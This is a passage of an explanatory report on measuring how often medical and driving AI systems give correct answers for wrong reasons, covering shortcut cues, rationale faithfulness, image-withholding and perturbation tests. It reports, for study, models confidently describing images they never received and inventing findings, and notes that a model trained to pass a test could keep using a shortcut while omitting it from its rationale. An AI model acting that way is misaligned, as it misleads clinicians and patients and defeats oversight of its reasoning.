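# Estimating how often AI systems are right for the wrong reasons in medicine and driving

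## What "right for the wrong reason" means and what to count

An AI system is right for the wrong reason when its output is correct but rests on something that has no proper bearing on the case. Suppose a hospital's skin-lesion model receives a photograph of a dark spot and outputs "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, and a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. But the model gave that answer because of a streak of purple ink that a surgeon had drawn beside the spot before the photograph. Surgeons mark lesions they already suspect, so ink and melanoma tend to appear together in this hospital's pictures, and the model learned the association in training.

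A cue of this kind is called a *shortcut*. It predicts the right answer in the test data, but it is not what the task's designers wanted to measure. The example resembles a real case. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues found that surgical ink raised the melanoma scores of a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device, and increased its false alarms on harmless moles.

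The quantity to estimate is the *wrong-reason rate*, the share of a system's correct outputs that rest on a bad reason. Any estimate needs a stated definition of "bad reason", and much of the difficulty is in defining it.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal it

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 of its own photographs, 200 of melanomas and 800 of harmless moles. Ink appears in 180 of the melanoma pictures and 40 of the others. A model that had learned nothing about skin, and answered "melanoma" only when it detected ink, would get 940 of the 1,000 right. Its *sensitivity*, the share of melanomas it catches, would be 90%, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless moles it correctly passes, would be 95%. At a clinic that photographs lesions before anyone marks them, the same model would miss every melanoma. Its accuracy would still be 80% if the mix of patients were the same, because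 it would pass all 800 moles as harmless.

The change between the hospital and the clinic is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use. Before the shift, the ink rule scores about as well as diagnosing from the lesion. Even after the shift, the fall in accuracy badly understates the damage. Real models seldom rely on the ink alone. A plausible one would use the ink in some pictures and the lesion in others, so the useful answer is a proportion.

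Most evaluations nonetheless report accuracy. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguished the reasoning outcome (the conclusion a model reaches) from the reasoning behaviour (the logic that leads there), and found that the great majority of work examines only the outcome. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of a set of hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references. EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulations did not establish anything about patient outcomes. If a hospital saw similar accuracy, most of the system's answers would be correct. An error review examines only the incorrect answers, so it would miss any correct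 answer reached for a wrong reason.

Driving has the same problem. A *driving vision-language-action model* takes camera images and vehicle data, often writes out its reasoning, and outputs a path for the car. Such a model might stop at a red light only because the car ahead has stopped. The path is safe and matches what a good driver would do, but with no car ahead, the same model might drive through the red light.

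### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

An early example of being right for the wrong reason is Hans, a horse that the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, concluded in 1904 that the act involved no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it wore blinders that hid them. It also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People tensed slightly as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. The horse stopped tapping when they relaxed. Von Osten did not know he was giving this cue.

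Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the horse's name for models that solve a task through unintended cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the term as equivalent to "shortcut". The best-known demonstration also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored very well. The researchers then drew heat maps, which divide a model's output score among the parts of the picture. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the other classifier, an older design, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a text tag, previously unnoticed, naming the photo's source. Removing the tag greatly lowered the older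 model's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's classification from "car" to "horse".

A later automated analysis in the same work found that the neural network also relied on an irrelevant cue. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures, and people inspecting its heat maps by hand had missed this.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped such findings as shortcuts, which they defined as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes moved to other corners,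 it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so tests on pictures of the same kind can't show which rule a network learned. That requires pictures for which the rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues also conceded that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", which matters a good deal for anyone trying to count these cases.

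Many AI systems explain their answers, but reading the explanations doesn't settle whether a system was right for the right reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Either can occur without the other. They imagined a system that explains its decisions by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted words would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. An explanation's usefulness is therefore no evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judges should have no part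 in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

### Three different failures

Many current medical systems are *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text. They usually write a *rationale*, the reasoning given before or alongside the answer. A system that writes a rationale can go wrong in three separate ways, and studies of "wrong reasons" do not always make clear which they measured.

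Whether a model relied on a shortcut depends on what determined its answer, regardless of the explanation it wrote. A *sound rationale* is a written explanation whose factual claims and steps are correct and support the answer. A *faithful rationale* names what actually determined the answer, whether or not that was a good basis for it. In each row below, the model correctly answers "melanoma".

| What determined the answer | What the rationale contains | Shortcut? | Sound? | Faithful? |
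|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ink | "A surgeon has marked this lesion. Surgeons mark lesions they suspect, so melanoma is likely." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ragged border | "The border is ragged, and only melanomas have ragged borders." | No | No | Yes |
| The ragged border | "The colour is uneven, which points to melanoma." (The colour is in fact uneven.) | No | Yes | No |
| The ink | "The border is ragged and the colour uneven, which points to melanoma." (Both are true.) | Yes | Yes | No |

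The rationale in the top row would pass a check of its claims and steps, because every claim is true and the conclusion follows with reasonable probability. A strict examiner would still object that repeating a surgeon's suspicion is not a diagnosis. The flaw is that the model presents the surgeon's opinion as though it were independent. The combination in the bottom row is dangerous because a dermatologist who read the rationale would find nothing to correct, yet the model would still fail on lesions without ink.

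The three failures therefore do not count towards a wrong-reason rate in the same way. Reliance on a shortcut is a fact about what an answer is based on. An unsound rationale is evidence about that basis only to the extent that it is faithful, because only then did the bad step help produce the answer. If the rationale is unfaithful, the error may be only in the text, and the answer may be based on sound reasons or on worse ones than those stated. A study in which doctors read rationales therefore measures how often rationales are unsound, and calling the result a wrong-reason rate assumes that the rationales are faithful. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) made this distinction explicit in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, where they scored only the reasoning "observable" in a response and declined to treat it as direct evidence of the model's internal process.

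An unsound rationale can do harm even if the model's answer didn't depend on it. A junior doctor who reads that only melanomas have ragged borders may repeat the mistake with the next patient.

### When the same cue is legitimate

Whether a cue counts as a wrong reason depends on the task, so a fixed list of forbidden cues won't work. A chest tube, which drains air or fluid from around the lung, is the correct thing for a model to use when its task is to identify the device in an X-ray. But when the task is to detect a collapsed lung, the tube may show only that somebody has already diagnosed and treated one. A model that relies on it would be useless for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Similarly, a driving system should brake when the car ahead brakes to keep a safe distance, but it shouldn't use that car as a substitute for seeing the traffic light.

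In *MedQA-MM*, a study of exam questions with medical images, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore defined shortcuts item by item. A cue counts as a shortcut if, in that particular question, it lets a model bypass the ability the score is meant to measure. They note that a chest tube may be the target finding, an arrow drawn on the image may define the task, and a patient's age or sex may be clinically necessary. They treated anything an automatic screen picked up only as a candidate. This makes counting slower, since someone with clinical knowledge has to decide case by case, but counting by category would wrongly include cases of good reasoning.

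### Choices that fix the number

Two careful people can audit the same outputs and report very different rates. Published rates also vary widely, partly because the models differ and partly because of decisions about what to count, which are easy to overlook in a summary.

The wrong-reason rate is the share of correct outputs that rest on a bad reason. Suppose an audit of 1,000 outputs finds 800 correct, and finds bad reasons behind 120 of the correct outputs and 150 of the 200 incorrect ones. The wrong-reason rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%. Dividing the 120 by all outputs gives 12%, and counting bad reasoning in both correct and incorrect outputs gives 27%. All three figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The 15% indicates how far to discount the accuracy score, while a hospital can use the 12% to work out how many patients are affected. The share of all outputs can rise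 even when the wrong-reason rate doesn't. If a model improves from 60% to 90% correct and its wrong-reason rate stays at 15%, the number of answers that are right for the wrong reason rises from 90 to 135 per thousand cases.

The count also depends on whether it includes lucky guesses, which rest on no reason at all. A blind guess on a question with five options is right one time in five. Wang and colleagues required that a shortcut enable *above-chance* answers, which excludes pure luck. But doctors who read the rationale attached to a lucky guess might well judge it unsound and count the answer as right for the wrong reason.

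The error rate depends on whether auditors judge a whole response, each step in it, or each concept it cites (such as a ragged border or uneven colour) against the image. Suppose every rationale has eight steps and 5% of all steps are wrong. If errors occur independently, the share of rationales with at least one wrong step is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If errors cluster in a few rationales, the share can be as low as 5%, and if no rationale has more than one, it is 40%. Auditors therefore cannot convert a per-step rate into a per-case rate without knowing how the errors cluster. If any error counts against a rationale, a model that writes short rationales will also tend to look better than one of equal quality that writes long ones, because long rationales have more steps that could be wrong.

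The count also depends on how severe an error must be to qualify. Few people would say that a correct diagnosis was right for the wrong reason because its rationale got a lesion's diameter slightly wrong, but most would if the rationale included an invented biopsy result. Jiang and colleagues proposed scales from 1 to 5 with a description for each point. On their scale for the validity of reasoning, a 3 means that one or two inferences are questionable but do not materially alter the main conclusion. A 2 means that important conclusions do not adequately follow from the evidence, and a 1 means that the errors invalidate the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment. Whether 3s count as failures may affect the rate more than any difference between two models. The same rubric flags safety-critical errors separately, which seems wise because an average can hide a single dangerous statement.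 It also scores completeness apart from accuracy, because an accurate rationale can still omit the one alternative diagnosis that a doctor must not miss.

Jiang and colleagues wanted clinicians to review the criteria for each case, and acknowledged that a general rubric cannot supply those judgements by itself. Two of their rules deserve wide adoption. Auditors should credit defensible reasoning that differs from the reference answer, since clinicians often infer the most likely explanation and can seldom prove it. And if auditors change the scoring rules after seeing outputs, they should keep the original ratings and rescore every affected response. Nobody has yet tested whether different raters agree when they use this rubric, so it is a sensible but unproven list of decisions.

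Experts can set the standard for soundness and decide which cues are legitimate. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even experts cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, and that this takes an experiment on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also advised against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation does not match the model. It is more useful to ask how often these mismatches occur, and in which kinds of cases.

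### Which test addresses which failure

The presence of ink in a photograph does not show that the model used it. Wang and colleagues rank the evidence for a shortcut from weakest to strongest. The weakest is a rule or a reviewer flagging a possible cue. The evidence is stronger if models can still answer the question without the image, and stronger again if their performance changes after a minimal edit that removes the cue but keeps the medical content and the correct answer. It is strongest when experts confirm that the edited question is still medically valid and that the edit reduced the shortcut.

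The main tests differ in which failure they can detect:

| Test | What the tester does | Failure it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | Withholds something the task needs, such as the image, and checks whether the model still answers correctly | Shortcut | Whether the model uses the image when it has it |
| Counterfactual perturbation of the input | Changes one feature, such as the ink, and checks whether the output changes as it should | Shortcut; also faithfulness, if the rationale cites that feature | Every cue the tester did not think to change |
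| Counterfactual perturbation of the reasoning | Alters a written step and checks whether the answer follows | Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning was any good |
| Expert reading | Has clinicians check the claims and steps | Soundness | What determined the answer |
| AI judge | Has a language model do that reading | Soundness | The same, plus the judge's own errors |
| Test under changed conditions | Runs the system where cue and answer no longer go together | Shortcut | Which cue was responsible |

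Perturbation tests need a baseline because a model's output may change even after an edit that should make no difference. A *control edit*, such as paraphrasing the question or removing a patch of plain skin the same size as the ink mark, provides this baseline. If removing the ink changes 9% of answers and removing plain skin changes 4%, only the 5-point difference is evidence of the ink's effect.

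For driving models, it also matters whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. An *open-loop* test scores one predicted path against a recording of what a human driver did. A *closed-loop* test has the model drive in simulation, where the scene reacts to it and its errors can build up. The model that stops only because the car ahead has stopped would pass an open-loop test on any recording with a car ahead. A closed-loop test would expose it only if the test included a red light on an empty road.

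Developers can also train a model until it passes one of these tests. The measured wrong-reason rate then falls, but the model may depend on bad reasons as much as before, a result known as *masking*. For instance, if developers reward a skin-lesion model for never mentioning ink, it could keep using the ink and leave it out of the rationale.

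## Withholding the image or the question

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs an image to answer a question is to ask the question again without the image. An auditor can run this kind of partial-input test on any vision-language model, including one available only through an online interface. The auditor can also keep the image and withhold the question text, or withhold both and leave only the answer options.

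### Running the test

Before anyone sees the model's answers, clinicians should choose questions that need the image. Many exam questions describe a patient so fully that a good doctor could answer without the image, and a model that does the same is not at fault. The model then answers each chosen question twice, with and without the image, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. The auditor keeps both answers and records refusals and cut-off answers separately from wrong ones.

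The last step is to compare the score without the image (the blind score) with the best score a model could earn by giving the same answer to every question. This baseline is 20% when the correct answers are spread evenly over five options, but it may be well above one divided by the number of options when they are spread unevenly. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language model received the text of questions about chest X-rays but not the X-rays. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than the vision-language models that did use the X-ray. However, it answered "yes" to nearly everything, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On another 1,400 questions, where slightly more than half the correct answers were "no", the same model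 scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have earned by always answering "no".

### GPT-5 without the pictures

Topol (2026), a cardiologist, announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests he and his colleagues had run on medical AI models. The team's 2025 preprint gives results on picture quizzes from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). On 1,141 JAMA questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.59% with the images and 82.91% without. Clinicians had rated the JAMA questions as mostly answerable from the text, so this small drop is not suspicious. On 743 NEJM questions, where the images matter more, GPT-5's score fell from 80.89% to 67.56% when the images were removed.

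The researchers then narrowed the NEJM set to 175 questions that clinicians said need the image. Each has five options.

| Model | 743 NEJM questions, with images | Without | 175 questions that need the image, with images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
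| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

On the 175 questions, GPT-5 got 116 right with the images (66.28%) and 66 right without them (37.71%). Guessing alone would earn about 35 correct answers in either condition. Subtracting those leaves 81 with the images and 31 without, so GPT-5 kept about 38% of its above-chance score when the images were removed. Without the correction for guessing, the figure would be 57%.

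If *a* is the accuracy with the image, *b* the accuracy without it and *c* the accuracy expected from chance, the plain ratio is *b*/*a* and the corrected ratio is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*). The correction assumes that a model answers some share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, so its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. On that assumption, solving for *k* shows that GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly without guessing when it had the images and 22% when it did not, which gives a corrected ratio of 38%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, the corrected ratio is between 35% and 42%.

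The correction removes the effect of pure luck, but real models also guess from partial knowledge, which it doesn't remove. A model that could rule out two of the five options from the text and then picked at random among the other three would score 33% without knowing any of the answers, and the formula would estimate that it knew 17% of them.

Correcting for chance matters most when guessing alone would score well. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They reported that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing, a plain ratio that isn't corrected for chance. One of the medical benchmarks consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% on it with the images and 50% by guessing without them would appear to keep 63% of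 its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to correct for guessing on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of them correctly without images and scored 65.5% with images, so its blind score was 67% of its score with images, or 52% after the correction. The same two ratios are 75% and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 49% and 31% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Asadi and colleagues also claim that every model's blind score exceeded the accuracy it gained from the images, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points with images. The claim therefore looks slightly too strong, although the counts come from a separate part of the study and may reflect a separate run.

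### Whether to tell the model that the image is missing

GPT-4o got only 6 of the 175 questions right without the images because it usually refused to answer and asked for the image, as a hospital would want. It kept 7% of its score by the plain ratio, which would make it look like the model that relied most on the images, but its refusals don't show how much it relies on the text when the image is there. Lotfinia and colleagues had the same problem with Google's Gemma-4-26B, which declined every question about whether a finding was present once they had removed the X-ray. Scoring refusals as wrong answers can push a model well below chance, which makes the corrected ratio meaningless.

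One remedy is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. The first didn't mention the missing image, while the second added that it had been removed and asked for a guess with a reason. The model was less accurate with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark that covers 30 subjects, it did better with the first prompt in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

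Asadi and colleagues think that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it assumes an image is present, and becomes more cautious when told to guess. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference. The prompts also named the benchmark, and the researchers found that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind score on two medical benchmarks. This suggests the model had some familiarity with the published questions or their style.

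Whatever the mechanism, an auditor who tells a model that the image is missing risks underestimating how well it can do without the image. For this reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which used medical exam questions, followed Asadi and colleagues in omitting images without telling the model. The safest course is to test models both with and without the announcement and report both scores.

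When an image is left out without notice, a model may describe it anyway. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, and for most models the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence. GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report with normal findings when asked to interpret a missing X-ray. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a much lower rate from work at Carnegie Mellon University, where Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases with omitted images. The rate evidently depends a lot on the prompt and on what counts as invention. Even at the lower rate, a detailed description of an image in a rationale is poor evidence that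 the model looked at one.

### Where the correct blind answers come from

One of the NEJM questions has no patient history, only a picture, the text "What is the diagnosis?" and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis, without the picture, and chose it again after the researchers shuffled the options. The published quiz may have been in their training data, or they may have learned which diseases tend to appear in picture quizzes.

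The stress tests included two changes to the options that help to narrow this down. When the researchers reordered the options, GPT-5's blind score on the 175 questions fell from 37.71% to 32.00%, a loss of ten questions. That drop is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation between runs, so it may not mean that the model had been using the position of the correct answer. After the same change, GPT-5's score with the images rose by eight questions, and o4-mini's blind score stayed the same.

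Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. GPT-5's blind score was 33.14% with one wrong option replaced in each question, 29.24% with two, 24.27% with three, and exactly 20%, the level of chance, with all four. GPT-5 therefore relied on the original wrong options and did not simply recognise the right answer. Either it remembered the set of options or the right answer stood out from the others.

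With the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.86% as the researchers replaced more of the options, most likely because the new wrong options were easy to rule out from the picture. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5 used the images on the original questions.

In another variant, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown". GPT-5 was not shown the image, so "unknown" would have been the honest choice, but its score rose by about five points. Discarding one of five options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, so the rise is about what one would expect if the model dismissed "unknown" and chose among the other four.

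Wang and colleagues tested such cues directly and on a larger scale, using 13 set-ups of openly available models and 7,706 medical questions with images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the image, question and options, 53.96% without the image, 43.84% without the question, and 29.71% with the options alone. Chance is about 22%, so the options carried some information, though much less than the question text did.

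Wang and colleagues tested which features of the options mattered by making what they call matched repairs. They took 306 questions in which the correct option was longer than the rest and had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two of the wrong options, leaving the correct one unchanged. Accuracy with full input, averaged over 17 model set-ups, fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options less often, so the edits drew answers towards the lengthened options and did not just make the questions harder in general.

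Two other repairs, on 101 questions each, had smaller effects. Rewording wrong options that stood out because of words like "always" or "never" lowered accuracy by 3.50 points. Removing location or preposition wording that set the correct option apart lowered it by 4.77 points.

These are among the best measurements in this literature because the models had the image throughout, so a fall in accuracy reflects a cue that they used under normal conditions. The edits may still have made some wrong answers more medically plausible as well as longer, although reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs medically valid. Lengthening the wrong options lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for MedGemma 27B, an open medical model from Google, but by only 1.8 points for GPT-5.4, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect.

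Another approach is to train a model to answer without images. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

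This result exposes a serious flaw in the benchmark: the wording of the questions and options gives away so much that a model can score highly without any skill at reading X-rays. The result is weaker evidence about the leading models, which scored lower and were not trained in the same way on the benchmark's patterns. The score of a model trained to guess from the text suggests how much a model could learn to exploit, but a model under audit may exploit much less. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because they had no chance to study 100,000 earlier questions from the same source.

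### Benchmarks with the easy questions removed

One way to handle questions that models can answer without the image is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean procedure removes any question that at least one of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74% of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, leaving 514. GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 65.5% on the full set to 41.1% on the remaining questions.

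B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, so the 74% is not the share of flawed questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. Including more models in the cleaning removes more questions. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores should be used only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

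The cleaning also distorts scores on the remaining questions. All the models got every one of these questions wrong without the image, so the text of many of them points to a wrong answer. A model that relied only on the text and gave the same answer each time it saw a question would score zero on them. This may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

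The cleaned set that Wang and colleagues built also has odd results. They selected and repaired 1,000 questions from a pool of 4,432, and the blind score on these is 5.21%. Random guessing would score at least 20%, so the low figure comes partly from choosing questions that blind models get wrong. With full input the models scored only 26.59%, and they did slightly better, at 28.47%, when given the image and options without the question.

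Some of the set's difficulty has nothing to do with vision. Wang and colleagues attributed 29 of 70 sampled wrong answers mainly to problems with the question or its data. They describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free. It is useful as a hard test, but a low score on it doesn't measure how often a model was right for the wrong reason on the original questions.

### Results on newer models

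Published tests on models from 2026 show the same pattern, with large differences between models and benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 medical and general questions. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, as with B-Clean. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 77.3 points on a benchmark of scanned documents, where the answer is printed in the image.

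By comparison, the counts from Asadi and colleagues imply a gain of about 22 points on MedXpertQA-MM for GPT-5.1. Their models could reason at length, while most of the models in the newer set had to answer within 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. A model that can't work through a hard case at length may gain little from the image. The GPT-5.5 results are also weak evidence about that model because they rest on only 805 questions with usable answers in both conditions.

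*PathoJev* (2026) reports how two versions of a specialist pathology system scored on a pathology benchmark with and without the images. With the images, the smaller version scored 94.6% and the larger one 95.1%. Without them, the smaller version dropped to 62.1% and the larger only to 86.2%. Although their ordinary scores were nearly identical, an auditor who had tested only one version without images could not have predicted how the other would score.

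Newer models also rarely point out that an image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions. Their accuracy averaged 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without them. When the images were withheld, the models acknowledged that one was missing in only 9.2% of their answers.

Length limits can distort these tests as well. *frontier binary500 summary* (2026), a results file from a medical leaderboard, lists image-reliance checks from August 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Between 5% and 15.6% of Kimi K3's text-only answers exceeded the length limit and dropped out of the analysis, which removed the questions on which it reasoned longest. The checks also used only the benchmark's 500 hardest questions, so the results don't represent the whole benchmark.

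### Why a blind score is not a wrong-reason rate

The test behind GPT-5's 38% measures what the model can do without the image. The wrong-reason rate concerns how the model used the image when it had it, so the test doesn't show that 38% of its correct answers rested on something else. For example, a doctor may suspect pneumonia from a patient's history and then confirm it on the X-ray. The diagnosis rested on the X-ray, even though the history would have been enough for a correct guess.

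Some evidence suggests that models behave like this too. In the averages from Wang and colleagues, adding the question text to the options raised accuracy by 24 points, adding only the image raised it by 14, and adding both raised it by 33. That is less than the sum of the separate gains, 38 points, which suggests that some questions could be answered from either source. On those questions, we can't tell from a correct blind answer which source the model used when it had both.

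The stress tests provide more direct evidence about GPT-5. The researchers replaced pictures in NEJM questions with pictures of a disease listed as a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.33% to 51.67%, so it followed the new picture about half the time. The researchers took the fall as a sign of shortcuts, but a model that ignored the pictures would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero. In the dermatomyositis question, GPT-5 switched correctly to endocarditis and to lichen planus, but went back to dermatomyositis when the picture showed porphyria. It may have missed some questions because it repeated a remembered answer, and others because it didn't recognise the new picture.

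A model's behavior without an image can also be a poor guide to its behavior with one. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same picture of a cat, or with random noise. The vision-language models that normally used the X-rays then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so they kept between 25% and 41% of their correct answers, those for which "no" was right. These retained answers reflect a default response to a meaningless picture and are not evidence that the models had ignored the real X-rays.

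A model that relies on the text may be using legitimate evidence, since age, symptoms or travel history can make one of five options more likely even when only the image can confirm the answer. *ModaLens* (2026) notes that when a model receives a radiologist's report with the X-ray, whether following the report is a failure depends on the task. For the 175 NEJM questions, it would be useful to know how doctors score without the pictures. If they got 30%, much of GPT-5's 37.71% would look like ordinary clinical judgement.

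These considerations suggest the blind score overstates the problem, but it can also understate it. Removing a photograph removes any surgical ink in it along with the lesion. A skin-lesion model that relied entirely on ink would do badly without the photograph, so it would pass the test as a model that uses the image. The same is true of arrows, labels and scanner marks.

Results for individual questions would settle some of this. GPT-5's two totals, 116 and 66 correct out of 175, do not determine how many questions it got right both times. The overlap could be anywhere from 7 to 66 questions, so the share of its 116 correct answers that it could also reach blind is between 6% and 57%. The simple ratio of the two totals, 66/116, is the upper limit of that range.

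Suppose GPT-5 got 50 questions right both with and without the image. It would then have got 66 right only with the image, 16 right only without it, and 43 wrong both times. A model that knew an answer from the text should seldom get it wrong when the image is added. If many questions were right only without the image, that would suggest that many of the correct answers given without it were luck, or that the images sometimes misled the model.

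Repeating the blind test with the options reordered each time would separate luck from knowledge more directly, because a random guesser has a 1 in 125 chance of getting the same five-option question right three times in a row. Clinicians could then read the questions the model reliably answers blind and decide whether the text of each contains a legitimate clue or a giveaway. The auditor would have to leave the picture in and change the clue to learn whether the model used that clue when it also had the picture.

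## Changing one clinical detail at a time

In a counterfactual perturbation test, the auditor picks a feature of the case and writes down whether and how the answer should change when that feature is edited. The auditor then edits only that feature, makes a control edit for comparison, and counts the answers that don't match the written expectation.

Researchers have to predict how each edit should affect the answer before they test the model, because almost any response can be explained afterwards. Some edits should change the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how easily clinical models' answers change, includes a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Changing the patient's weight to 100 kg should raise the answer from 1,500 units to 3,000. *MedEinst* (2026) makes similar edits to diagnostic cases. In one pair, a long list of symptoms stays the same, but changing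 the patient's history from a collapsed lung to a clot in a deep vein changes the correct diagnosis. Other edits, such as changing the patient's sex when it is irrelevant to the case, should not affect the answer.

The edits need checking, because a model might appear to ignore a change that was not made properly. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 altered hospital notes, each with one vital sign or demographic detail changed. A language model had located the vital signs in the original notes, and a manual check found errors in about 5% of them, which the researchers corrected.

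### Why every edit needs a control

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The 0.8-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

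The control should alter about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues paraphrased patient cases and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. Rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, while rewording 60% changed 14%. An auditor who used a complete paraphrase as the control for a one-word edit would therefore underestimate the edit's effect.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of 100 patient cases, which had concluded that gender and writing style sway models' triage advice. When they compared these changes with paraphrases of matching size, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. All five concerned exclamations and other colourful language, and all came from the smaller of two models. The method can detect a large effect. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models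 changed 87% and 96% of their answers.

Repeating the original question is not an adequate control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits had more effect than ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than a paraphrase would produce. A null result does not rule out bias either, because a test with 100 cases could easily miss a small one, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the clinical meaning makes real effects harder to detect.

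### Removing the reasons a model cites

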